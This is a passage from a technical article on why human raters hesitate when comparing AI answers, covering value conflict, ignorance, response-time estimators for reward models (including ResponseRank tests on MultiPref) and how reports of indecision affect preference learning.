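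To measure value conflict, Alvarez and Brehm counted each person's considerations for and against abortion and multiplied the two counts. The product is large only when a person has many considerations on both sides. It significantly predicted noise on five of the seven questions, and they concluded that much of the public was ambivalent about abortion. In their study of racial policy, they tested whether clashes between core beliefs such as individualism and authoritarianism made people's answers about four policies more variable, and concluded that the variability came from uncertainty instead. Their later book, *Hard Choices, Easy Answers* (2002), classifies attitudes toward abortion and euthanasia as ambivalent and racial attitudes as uncertain.

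The contrast between abortion and racial policy fits what many people would expect, but it comes from studies that relied on information people already had. Well-informed people differ from others in many ways. They may have thought about the issue more often or be better at answering survey questions, and either could make their answers more predictable even if no new fact had settled the issue for them.

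*Difficult Choices* (Keele and Park, 2006) explains a more basic problem with the statistical model. Yes-or-no answers reveal only the ratio of the lean to the spread. A person with a lean of 1 and a spread of 2 says yes 69 percent of the time, and so does a person with a lean of 0.5 and a spread of 1. The first might be torn and the second nearly indifferent. The model can distinguish them only because the researcher decided in advance which characteristics affect the lean and which affect the spread. Asking each person again doesn't help, since more answers only give a better estimate of the same 69 percent.

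Keele and Park also tested the model on simulated data, where the true values are known. With 1,000 observations and all the right variables, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 82 to 86 percent of the time, so effects look significant too often. When they replaced one of the variables behind the lean with a close stand-in (a correlation of 0.9), the estimates were off by 60 to 70 percent, including those for the spread. Survey measures of people's values are rarely as good as that stand-in.

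Keele and Park then recalculated the margins of error for the abortion study by drawing 1,000 new samples from its data. Value conflict and firmness of opinion each remained significant on three of the seven questions, down from five. They say that much of the evidence for ambivalence vanishes. That seems a little strong, because chance alone would produce an average of only 0.35 significant results across seven questions. The abortion data still contain some sign of value conflict, but the model can't show how much of it is really a weak lean.

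In Keele and Park's simulations, a version of the model for graded answers, with four ordered categories, had more accurate margins of error than the yes-or-no version when it included the right variables. Its margins were then nearly correct, but without those variables it did just as badly as the yes-or-no version. A developer who wants to estimate noise separately from preference should therefore collect graded ratings, but the grades won't make up for poor measures of what raters value or know.

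Developers, unlike survey researchers, can give raters the information themselves. Suppose a random half of the raters see a short leaflet about the drug beside the two answers, and the others see a leaflet of the same length about something irrelevant. If ignorance caused the even split and the leaflet favours one answer, the informed group should move towards that answer. The developer would need about 90 raters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a move from 50 to 70 percent. Random assignment controls for differences in education and experience, and the irrelevant leaflet controls for the extra reading.

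If raters' choices change clearly after they read the leaflet, that is good evidence that they hesitated out of ignorance, although they might also take the leaflet as a hint about which answer the developer wants. Pharmacists can serve as a check because they already know what the leaflet contains. If their choices change too, the leaflet is affecting them in some way other than by giving them new information.

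If the raters' answers don't change, the result is harder to interpret. The raters may be torn or nearly indifferent, or they may have needed a different fact, such as how long the patient has been well. They may also have ignored the leaflet. A developer could check this by asking about its contents afterwards, and could then offer raters who understood it a second leaflet with other facts.

Information can even create conflict. Suppose kindness always pulls towards the gentle answer with strength 0.8, while candour pulls towards the blunt one with strength 0.8 if stopping is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. A rater who doesn't know whether stopping is dangerous uses the average pull for candour, 0.4. With equal weights, the tallies are 0.2 for the blunt answer and 0.4 for the gentle one, which is enough for a preference under the earlier thresholds. When the rater learns that stopping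 is dangerous, both tallies become 0.4 and the rater is torn. The leaflet has given the rater an accurate view of a difficult choice, though a developer who looked only at hesitation would think it had failed.

### Letting raters talk to each other

A leaflet helps only if the developer knows which fact is missing. Discussion can help even when the developer doesn't, because one rater may know what another lacks. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) studied discussion among online workers who had labelled the same items differently, using one task with objective answers and one that was more subjective. Whether the workers could resolve a case depended on how far apart they were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it.

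The last two factors make it harder to use discussion to diagnose why raters disagree. If raters still disagree after a brief exchange of "I just like B more", they may have different values, or nobody may have mentioned the leaflet yet. Continued disagreement is weak evidence about the cause unless the raters have had a proper discussion.

Discussion can work very well when there is a right answer and somebody can argue for it. In *Cicero* (2018), online workers argued over several rounds about the answers to a word-association game, and their individual accuracy rose from 67 to 99 percent. Earlier systems had let each worker give only one argument, which left little chance to uncover a misconception. A rater who thinks the patient can safely stop tomorrow might need the same kind of exchange. Asking where the belief came from might correct it, whereas just telling the rater that someone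 else disagrees won't.

In *CRoW* (2023), a test of AI systems' common sense, human evaluators discussed the items they disagreed on. The most common reasons for disagreement were subtle facts that some of them hadn't known, and questions that were ambiguous or too open. The first reason is ignorance and the second is an unclear task. Value conflict was not among the common reasons, but a test of common sense would seldom provoke it.

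Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that ignorance was the cause. Raters may give way because they are nearly indifferent and someone else cares more, or because they are tired and someone else keeps talking. A confident rater with a false belief may also win over a hesitant one who was right. The developer could check whether raters really changed their minds by asking each of them again in private, ideally some days later. If they return to their first answers, they were probably being polite.

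Raters' comments to each other may be more informative than whether they agree. "The leaflet says to reduce it over six weeks" supplies a fact. "I thought we were only judging accuracy" reveals unclear instructions, and "I know, but he still deserves to hear it gently" suggests that the facts aren't the problem. Raters can make up reasons here too, but in a discussion, unlike on a form, a colleague can object to them.

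Some projects use discussion to write rules instead of settling single cases. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a system that picks out items where disagreement between people is the main source of uncertainty. Participants explain the criteria behind their judgments, then propose a guideline for similar items. This should work well if they disagreed because they read the task differently. If they hold different values, the guideline has to favour one side or strike a compromise, and later raters will agree because they are following it.

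Discussion also starts from disagreement between raters, which is separate from hesitation. Two pharmacists might both feel torn and press different buttons. After ten minutes of discussion, they may find they agree that the drug is dangerous to stop, that the candid answer is clearer and the other kinder, and that both qualities matter about equally. Their votes would still count as an unresolved disagreement, although they differ only on which button to press.

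## What do reward models infer from slow answers?

Repeated questions, leaflets and discussions all take up raters' time, but rating software can log decision times while people work, with almost no extra effort. Several recent methods use these times to train reward models, and all of them treat a slow answer as a sign of a weak preference.

### Dividing choices by times

The basic estimator comes from the drift-diffusion model with drift $v$ and boundaries at $a$ and $-a$. Let $c$ be 1 if the rater picks A and −1 if the rater picks B, and let $T$ be the decision time without any reading. The earlier formulas for choices and times then give

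$$E[c] = \tanh(av), \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av), \qquad \frac{E[c]}{E[T]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

The $\tanh$ term cancels when mean choice is divided by mean time, so the ratio is proportional to preference strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first preference-learning algorithm built on this ratio. The ratio is high when a rater picks A quickly every time and near zero when the rater wavers.

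With $a = v = 1$, the rater picks A 88 percent of the time, so the mean choice is 0.88 minus 0.12, or 0.76. The mean decision time is also 0.76, so the ratio is 1, which is the correct value. If the rater also spends 0.5 units reading and nobody subtracts it, the mean recorded time rises to 1.26 and the estimate falls to about 0.60, although the rater likes A as much as before.

Leftover reading time distorts strong preferences most. The same half unit cuts an estimate of 3 to 1.20, but an estimate of 0.1 only to 0.07. If every pair takes equally long to read, the estimates stay in the right order. If the answers differ in length, the order can change. A rater with $v = 1$ on a long pair gets an estimate of 0.60, while a rater with $v = 0.7$ on a pair that takes no time to read gets 0.70.

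Caution causes a similar problem, because the ratio gives $v/a$ rather than $v$. The hasty rater ($a = 1$, $v = 1$) and the cautious one ($a = 2$, $v = 0.5$) from the earlier example choose A equally often, but their ratios are 1 and 0.25. The hasty rater's preference is twice as strong, yet it looks equally strong from choices alone and four times as strong from the ratio. This doesn't matter when comparing the preferences of one rater whose caution never changes. But if a rater is more careful with medical questions than with jokes, their medical preferences will look weaker than they are.

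The developer also has to average $c$ and $T$ separately before dividing. In the example with $a = v = 1$, averaging the individual ratios $c/T$ gives about 1.68, because a few very quick answers produce huge values. Most rating projects show each pair to each rater only once, so they have nothing to average unless they pool several raters or similar pairs.

### Where the extra information comes from

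Li and colleagues give the example of an online shopper who skips nearly every product. The choices show that the shopper doesn't want those products, but not how strongly the shopper rejects each one. A quick skip suggests a stronger rejection than a slow one.

With $a = 1$ and $n$ answers, the variance of the estimated $v$ is about $\cosh^2(v)/n$ from choices alone and $v/(n\tanh v)$ from the ratio. The last column of the table shows the gain, which is the first variance divided by the second.

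| Drift $v$ | Chance of picking A | Mean time | Answers needed without times, per answer with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

These figures assume that people follow the model exactly and that the developer knows their reading time. Even under these favorable assumptions, response times add almost nothing when the preference is weak. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own theory and simulations. Response times help most with quick answers, where they separate a strong preference from a very strong one, and least with pairs on which raters hesitate.

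### From snacks to reward models

The algorithm by Li and colleagues looks for a person's favourite option within a fixed total time. It describes each option by a list of features and assumes that its value is a weighted sum of them. If $x$ is the difference in features between two options and $\theta$ is the person's weights, the drift is $x^\top\theta$. The algorithm estimates the weights by linear regression on the ratios:

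$$\hat\theta = \Big(\sum_x n_x\, x x^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_x n_x\, x\, \frac{\sum_i c_{x,i}}{\sum_i t_{x,i}}$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of times the person has answered pair $x$, and $c_{x,i}$ and $t_{x,i}$ are the choice and decision time on occasion $i$. The result approaches $\theta/a$ as the answers to each pair accumulate, which ranks the options in the same order as $\theta$. In each round, the algorithm asks questions until the time for that round runs out, estimates the weights again and drops the options that seem worst.

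To test the algorithm on realistic data, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of food choices, then simulated new choices and response times from the fitted models. In all three, the algorithm identified the favourite more reliably when it used response times. Leaving the non-decision time in the response times made little difference. That is reassuring for pictures of snacks, where the simulations held non-decision time constant, but it provides little evidence about answers that take a minute to read. The researchers also warn that response times may be unreliable when crowd workers' attention wanders.

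A reward model for AI answers needs more flexibility, since its training data contain few repeated pairs and its scores are rarely a simple weighted sum. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the ratio to this setting. A second model, $t(X)$, predicts the mean decision time for a pair $X$ from its content. If $a = 1$ and the choice is coded as $Y = \pm1$, the obvious way to estimate the score difference $r(X)$ is to minimise the average of $(Y - r(X)\,t(X))^2$, but this passes any error in the predicted time into the scores. If the predicted time is 20 percent too long, the estimated score difference is 17 percent too small.

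Their remedy has two stages. The developer first fits the time model and a rough reward model $\tilde r$, which can come from choices alone. The second stage holds both fixed and finds the $r$ that minimises

$$E\Big[\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

The new term compares the recorded time with the predicted one and corrects for the gap. If $t^*$ and $r^*$ are the true mean time and score difference, the error that remains is

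$$r - r^* = \frac{(t - t^*)(\tilde r - r^*)}{t}$$

Because the two errors multiply, a time prediction that is 20 percent too long and a rough score that is 20 percent too low leave a final error of only 3 percent. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums of features, the variance of the choices-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the scores, while the variance of their own estimate grows polynomially. They also prove error bounds for more flexible models such as neural networks.

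Their further claim that a small mistake about the non-decision time has only a second-order effect on the scores looks too optimistic. Suppose every recorded time still includes half a unit of reading. A time model trained on those records will also predict the extra half unit, so $T - t(X)$ averages zero and the new term corrects nothing. With a true score difference of 1, the best fit is again 0.76 divided by 1.26, or 0.60. The method protects against a poor prediction of the mean time, but not against timing that starts too early. They do acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks.

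They simulated all of the choices and response times. One test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of AI-generated images, and used scores from a model called PickScore in place of people's true preferences. The new method recovered the scores more accurately than a method that used choices alone in every setting. In one set of simulations with 2,000 pairs and an unknown boundary, the mean squared error fell from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest boundary and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. The effect on decisions was smaller. At the lowest boundary, the value lost by picking worse options fell from 0.298 to 0.254, and the obvious method without the correction did just as well.

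The ratio can also be used to adapt a reward model to a person who wasn't in its training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They give it a few of a new person's choices as input, and it predicts the person's next choice without retraining. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on choices alone will make wrong predictions for some new people, however many examples it receives.

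Sun and colleagues conclude that choices can't carry enough information for this task, but their proof doesn't establish that. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model could recover a person's weights from enough varied choices. The simplified transformer fails with choices alone because it must apply one fixed linear formula to its summary of the examples, and the correct formula isn't linear. Replacing each choice with the ratio of mean choice to mean time makes the correct formula linear. The proof takes those means over many people who share the same preferences, and the error vanishes only as the number of such people and the number of examples both grow.

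In simulations, adding response times raised accuracy for a new type of person from 78.3 to 89.1 percent with the one-layer transformer and from 69.4 to 87.5 percent with GPT-2, a small language model. For familiar types, accuracy fell from 93.6 to 87.8 percent with the transformer and from 92.5 to 90.5 percent with GPT-2. The researchers also used one of Li and colleagues' datasets, which contains the choices and response times of 42 people choosing between food gambles. There, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on new groups of people from 63.1 to 70.5 percent with 16 examples, but only from 58.1 to 60.5 percent with four.

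The food gambles are better evidence than simulations because the response times came from real people. But the features in that test were each person's own ratings of the foods. A developer has no comparable ratings of AI answers, so the reward model has to predict from the text what a rater might like.

| Method | Boundary | Reading and other non-decision time | Times in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
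| Li and colleagues | unknown, constant for each person | known, constant and subtracted | simulated from models of people's food choices |
| Sawarni and colleagues | the same for all raters, known or unknown | known and subtracted | simulated |
| Sun and colleagues | fixed at one level for everybody | not in the model | simulated, plus 42 people choosing food |

None of these tests used written AI answers. All three methods also assume that any slowness not due to reading comes from a small net difference between the options, so they can't tell the torn pharmacist from a nearly indifferent rater with the same net preference and caution. A rater who has never heard of the drug and guesses quickly would reasonably get an estimate near zero, but only if he answers often enough for his guesses to cancel out. From a single quick guess, the methods would infer a strong preference.

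### Ranking answers by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid most of these assumptions. It requires only that faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of comparable ratings, and it never converts seconds into preference strength.

The developer first puts each rater's comparisons into a separate group, so that a naturally slow rater doesn't appear to have weak preferences about everything. The groups can be divided further, for example by text length. Within each group, the developer sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry with a score of 0 at the end. Let $s_i$ be the reward model's lead for the chosen answer over the rejected one in the $i$-th fastest comparison. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, gives the observed order of $k$ comparisons the probability

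$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

and training minimises $-\log P$. The 1 in the denominator belongs to the dummy entry, since $e^0 = 1$. It pushes every lead above zero, which means that the reward model should favour the answer the rater chose. The rest of the formula pushes the leads for faster answers above those for slower ones. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes $\sigma(s_1)$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so a developer can mix in ratings that have no recorded time.

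Suppose a rater decides one pair in 5 seconds and another in 20. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.7 higher than the rejected one on the quick pair and 0.5 higher on the slow pair, the response-time loss is 0.87. Swapping the two leads raises it to 1.76. The Bradley–Terry losses add up to 0.64 in both cases, because that model doesn't use response times to determine which lead should be larger.

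The researchers first tested the method on simulated raters, in 100 runs with 50 training comparisons each. They gave five groups of ratings different random speeds. The table shows how often each model predicted new choices correctly.

| Simulated data | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without grouping | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in choices or times | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
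| Noisy choices, times drawn separately | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion process | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank also recovered the sizes of the differences better. The correlation between the true and predicted sizes rose from 0.50 to 0.56 on the drift-diffusion data and from 0.53 to 0.68 on the other noisy data. But the gains were smallest for the drift-diffusion process, which is the most realistic of the three. The last two columns also show that using inaccurate response times is worse than ignoring them, since scores were about nine points lower with shuffled times than with none.

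### Real raters and AI answers

The next test used MultiPref, the collection of AI answers with four raters per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on one randomly chosen rating per pair. They left out ties and texts of more than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Theirs is the only one of the four projects to test decision times on written AI answers, though not on very long ones.

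The version with real response times grouped ratings by rater and by eight ranges of text length, and ranked at most two comparisons at a time to limit the effect of noise. Other versions replaced the times with a random order, the strength of preference each rater had stated ("slight" or "clear"), or agreement among the four raters. RewardBench 2 then tested the reward models on new kinds of prompts. The scores are averages over 30 runs.

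| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Decision time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among raters | 55.6 |

Ranking by real response times did no better than ranking in a random order, and both did about five points worse than leaving the ranking out. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, real times and the random order both seemed to help a little (72.4 and 72.2 percent correct, against 70.9 for Bradley–Terry). But Bradley–Terry reached 74.2 percent when the researchers stopped its training one pass earlier, so the ranking probably helped only by keeping the model from fitting the training data too closely.

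Stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.414$). The scale had only two levels, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different level to rank against. The researchers also point out that people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy.

Agreement gained 3.0 points and matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. It isn't a free signal, though, because it takes four ratings of every pair. The researchers calculated it as

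$$\text{agreement} = \frac{(\text{clear for} - \text{clear against}) + 0.5\,(\text{slight for} - \text{slight against})}{4}$$

where "for" and "against" refer to the majority's preferred answer. The extra ratings alone don't seem to explain the gain. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model to match the average opinion of the four raters, it scored 0.4 points below the ordinary version. Nor does the result prove that agreement measures how strongly one person feels. In the kidney experiments, a slight preference that nearly everybody shared produced a large majority. Counting slight preferences as half reduces this problem here, but doesn't remove it.

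### Why didn't the real times help?

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the logged times included more than the time raters took to choose an answer. MultiPref's raters also had to say how strong their preference was, compare the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justify their judgments. A rater who picks an answer within seconds may then spend two minutes on the form. This is a good explanation, and it would apply even if every rater hesitated for the same reason.

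Another possibility is that the times mix several causes of slowness. The researchers have direct evidence for one cause, the difficulty of the task. Within a typical rater, the rank correlation between time and text length was 0.47. The correlation between time and agreement was only −0.05 over all the ratings and −0.08 within a typical rater, and the latter shrank to −0.05 when the researchers also grouped the ratings by length. Longer texts took more time and divided raters slightly more, so part of what looked like a sign of preference strength was an effect of length.

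Removing the effect of length didn't make the method work, however. The researchers tried dividing length into between 2 and 32 ranges, and the results hardly changed. So if mixed causes are to blame, causes other than length must be mostly responsible.

Grouping by rater controls for traits that a rater brings to every pair, such as reading speed, but it can't remove the effects of conflict and ignorance, which vary from one pair to the next. The researchers acknowledge that slow answers sometimes come from weighing "highly valued but conflicting options". An imagined rater with four pairs shows how the ranking could go wrong.

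| Pair | Time | Actual preference | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a drug the rater has never heard of | 10 seconds | none, a guess | 1 |
| Short answers, one plainly wrong | 15 seconds | strong | 2 |
| One candid answer, one kind answer | 60 seconds | torn, slight lead | 3 |
| Long answers, one plainly wrong | 90 seconds | strong | 4 |

ResponseRank would train the reward model to give the largest reward gap to the pair the rater guessed on. Grouping pairs by length would remove the last pair from the comparison, but the guessed pair would still rank above the short pair in which one answer is plainly wrong.

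Errors like these could explain the result. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement scores, the version that ranked up to five comparisons at once performed worse than the Bradley–Terry baseline. Rankings of two, like those used for response times, were more robust.

A third explanation is chance, which can make the correlation weak without any special cause. If a rater followed the drift-diffusion model perfectly, with $a = 1$, and had $v = 1$ on half of the pairs and $v = 0.1$ on the rest, the correlation between preference strength and a single decision time would still be only about −0.16. The correlation in MultiPref is half of that, −0.08, but preference strength there is estimated only roughly, from agreement among four people.

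The experts who judged maths students in Burleigh's study showed a stronger link between time and disagreement (0.32), and their narrow criteria left little room for value conflict. This result is consistent with mixed causes, but also with the other explanations, because the experts used a simpler form and each time was a median of three.

In MultiPref, text length was one cause of slow answers that was not separated from the others, and the influence of conflict and ignorance remains untested. A new dataset could separate the explanations by stopping the timer when the rater picks an answer, before any other questions appear. If the other questions on the form were the problem, the new times should be useful. If they aren't, mixed causes or chance become more likely explanations.

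MultiPref's existing ratings also allow a partial test. Two of the four raters for each pair had a graduate degree in a relevant field, and the other two were ordinary crowd workers. If uninformed raters weaken the link between response time and preference strength by guessing quickly or puzzling slowly, the specialists' times should follow preference strength more closely than the crowd workers' times. A stronger link among the specialists would suggest that ignorance is part of the problem, but the absence of one wouldn't rule out value conflict, because specialists may still feel torn.

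## What goes wrong in a reward model when the causes are mixed up?

A developer who can't tell why raters hesitated will probably treat every hesitation alike, but the four causes call for different responses.

If a rater has never heard of the drug, the developer can supply the leaflet or pass the pair to a pharmacist. If a pharmacist is torn between candour and kindness, the developer should record which answer is better in which respect, and by how much. The developer can then decide openly which quality comes first, train the AI system to ask how much the patient wants to know, or commission a third answer that is both candid and kind. If two very long answers have tired a rater, the developer can shorten them, highlight the passages that differ or clarify the guidelines. If the answers are about equally good, "tie" is the correct label, and further work on the pair wastes money.

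### What a score difference of zero does

If raters split evenly in all four cases, each pair gets a score difference of zero, and the next stage of training uses only the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual aim of that stage, which is to find the behaviour $\pi$ that maximises

$$E[R(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

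where $\pi_0$ is the system's behaviour beforehand and the second term is a penalty for moving away from it. The solution multiplies the old odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{(R_A-R_B)/\lambda}$. If the scores are equal, the odds don't change.

A system that gave each answer half the time will therefore keep doing so. This is harmless for the near-identical answers. For the pharmacist's pair, chance decides which patients get the candid answer and which get the kind one. For the pair the raters guessed on, half the patients get the wrong advice about stopping the drug, a loss of 0.4 per patient on the earlier scale.

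A small score difference can do more harm than no difference. Suppose raters who know nothing about the drug slightly favour the tidier answer, by 52.5 to 47.5 percent, which gives it a score lead of 0.1. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of that answer by 7.4, and the system now gives it 88 percent of the time, so its advice on the drug depends on how the two answers were laid out.

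### Dropping, down-weighting and asking more people

Developers can also treat hesitant ratings as bad data. Suppose 200 people compare two answers. A hundred choose readily, and 90 of them pick the blunt answer. The other hundred hesitate and split evenly.

| Treatment of the hesitant ratings | Share for the blunt answer | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Count in full | 70% | 0.85 |
| Count at one fifth of the weight | 83% | 1.61 |
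| Drop | 90% | 2.20 |

If the hesitant raters were guessing, 2.20 is the better estimate of what informed people prefer, and dropping the guesses corrects an error. If they understood both answers and felt torn, 0.85 correctly describes how the whole group chooses, and dropping their ratings makes a divisive answer look like a clear favourite. The developer would see the same 200 ratings in both cases.

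Dropping hesitant ratings doesn't even reliably remove ignorance. It removes ratings from people who know they don't know the answer but keeps ratings from people who are confidently wrong, so confident mistakes make up a larger share of the remaining data.

More raters can help if most people are slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 55 percent chance of choosing the safe advice, a majority of 101 raters will choose it about 84 percent of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 45 percent, the majority will be wrong about 84 percent of the time, and asking one pharmacist would be cheaper and better. When raters are torn, a larger panel gives a more precise measure of how people resolve the conflict, which is useful, but the votes still don't record that the choice was hard. When raters are nearly indifferent, extra votes only confirm the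 tie.

### Forced answers in simulation

Flanigan and Si tested how forced choices affect a learning program, using simulated people who follow their two-tally model. Each decision involved five possible recipients of some good, described by five features, and the simulated person gave each feature a weight. The program compared recipients in pairs, chose each question based on how much it would reduce uncertainty about the weights, and stopped when its estimates settled. It assumed a Bradley–Terry model throughout. Flanigan and Si repeated this with 40 random sets of true weights and set both indecision thresholds at 0.25.

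The simulated people answered as the program expected when they had a clear preference, but fell back on one of three habits when they were conflicted or indifferent. The table shows the loss when the program then chose recipients using the weights it had learned. The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst recipient. The worst-case loss is the largest possible loss on any one decision, as a share of the largest such gap.

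| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the recipient most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The weights themselves were further off, with a total error between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible. The error was negligible when people resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

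A rater of AI answers might have the second habit. Suppose the pharmacist gives candour a weight of 0.6 and kindness 0.4, and one pair has pulls of +0.4 for candour and −0.6 for kindness. Weight times pull comes to 0.24 on each side, so she is exactly torn. If she always settles such cases in favour of candour, the program fits her consistent choices by giving candour a higher weight. In the simulations, people with this habit appeared to give their top feature 0.13 more weight than they really did, and the program overestimated that weight in 38 of 40 runs. For people who favoured recipients like themselves, the estimated weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs. When people tossed a coin instead, the estimates still had errors, but they didn't lean in either of these directions.

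The small average losses are good news for a developer who only wants sensible choices in ordinary cases, because slightly wrong weights usually pick the same recipient as the correct ones. The worst case probably matters more for a reward model, because training searches for answers with high scores and may find errors that randomly drawn decisions rarely expose. The simulations didn't include such a search, and they used five known features, so the percentages don't apply to AI answers.

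### Letting people say that they are undecided

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let people report indecision and compared several programs over 100 questions. One program used the reports, another dropped them, and a third received only forced choices from ideal people whose answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. These are the results with both thresholds at 0.4. Weight error is the sum of the absolute errors and can't exceed 2.

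| Program | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Drops reports of indecision | 0.34 | 1.8% |

Dropping the reports did the most harm. Asking more questions may not fix this, because the remaining answers are a biased sample. The three earlier pairs with a net direction of 0.10 illustrate the problem. The next table uses the noise level from the simulations and thresholds of 0.25.

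| Pulls | State | Picks A | Picks B | Undecided | Share for A after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8, −0.6 | conflict | 32% | 6% | 62% | 84% |
| +0.4, −0.2 | prefers A | 56% | 15% | 29% | 79% |
| +0.2, 0 | indifference | 0% | 0% | 100% | no data |

With ideal forced choices, A would win 73 percent of the time in all three pairs. Dropping the hesitant responses makes the pair that people found hardest appear to have the strongest preference.

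The reports help by narrowing the range of possible weights. Suppose the pulls are +0.8 for candour and −0.8 for kindness, and $w$ is the weight of candour. The valence is 0.8 and the net direction is $1.6w - 0.8$. Leaving noise aside, a forced pick for the candid answer shows only that $w$ is above 0.5, which rules out half of its possible range. A report of conflict means that the net direction is smaller than 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in size, so $w$ must lie between 0.375 and 0.625, which rules out three quarters of the range.

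Yet a program that received only the label "undecided" learned nearly as fast as one that received "conflicted" or "indifferent". If the aim is to learn weights quickly, a single button for indecision therefore seems to be enough, and raters needn't name a state that they may find hard to identify.

The likely reason is that the program already had the pulls. If they are +0.8 and −0.8, the valence is 0.8 whatever the weights, so an undecided person must be conflicted. If they are +0.05 and −0.05, the person must be indifferent. A reward model has no such list of pulls, so a separate label for conflict could be more useful there, though nobody has shown that it is. Flanigan and Si also give a reason for the distinction that is unrelated to speed. They argue that indifference shows where people can compromise without giving up much, and conflict shows where a decision is morally difficult.

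The result doesn't extend to ignorance, because every simulated person knew all five features of every recipient. Suppose a rater cares only about the patient's safety, so his weight for safety is 1 and his weight for quick relief from side effects is 0. He compares advice to reduce the dose over six weeks with advice to stop tomorrow. The developer knows that the first scores 0.8 higher on safety and the second scores 0.8 higher on quick relief. The rater doesn't know which is safer and presses "undecided". By the same calculation as before, the program infers that his weight for safety is between 0.375 and 0.625, so it underestimates his concern for safety because he lacked knowledge. A separate button for missing knowledge would prevent that mistake if he used it.

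Real people might also press "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, and the gains may be smaller when a program doesn't choose its own questions. The benefit remained when the program had to learn the thresholds as well as the weights. To apply the model more widely, they propose asking people to state their priorities in words and give reasons as they compare options, and using the comparisons to estimate the weights. For AI answers, this would record the trade-off that a torn rater's pick leaves out, but they have not tested it.

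### When uncertainty about facts reveals values

Although ignorance can damage the data, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty about facts can also make a person's values easier to learn. In one of their examples, nobody would quarantine a traveller who tests negative on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision reveals nothing about the decision-maker's values. When a traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the decision-maker weighs public health against freedom of movement.

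The mathematics fits the advice about the drug. Let $q$ be the probability that stopping suddenly is dangerous. Recommending a slow reduction is a mistake if stopping is harmless, and that mistake costs $c$. Recommending that the patient stop tomorrow is a mistake if stopping is dangerous, and it costs $1-c$. The expected costs are

$$\text{slow reduction: } (1-q)\,c \qquad\qquad \text{stop tomorrow: } q\,(1-c)$$

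The slow reduction is at least as good whenever $q \ge c$. If a rater recommends it when the risk is only 20 percent, then $c$ is at most 0.2, and the rater considers dangerous advice at least four times as bad as needless side effects. If $q$ is always 0 or 1, every $c$ between 0 and 1 leads to the same choices. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then learn $c$ reliably, however many decisions it observes.

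They also prove how many decisions are enough. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, a learner needs at most

$$m = \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how often the probabilities fall near $c$. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to come within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If they fall near $c$ only a tenth as often, the number rises to about 740. Close calls, on which people are most likely to hesitate, are therefore the most informative decisions in this setting, and a developer who dropped them would lose the data that reveal $c$.

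The proof requires the learner to know what the chooser knew. Suppose a rater recommends stopping tomorrow. He may think the risk is 20 percent and consider both mistakes equally bad ($q = 0.2$, $c = 0.5$). Or he may know the risk is 80 percent and consider needless side effects nine times as bad as danger ($q = 0.8$, $c = 0.9$). In the first case he may need a leaflet about the risk, while in the second he has unusual values. Ordinary rating data can't distinguish these cases because they include his choice but not his estimate of the risk.

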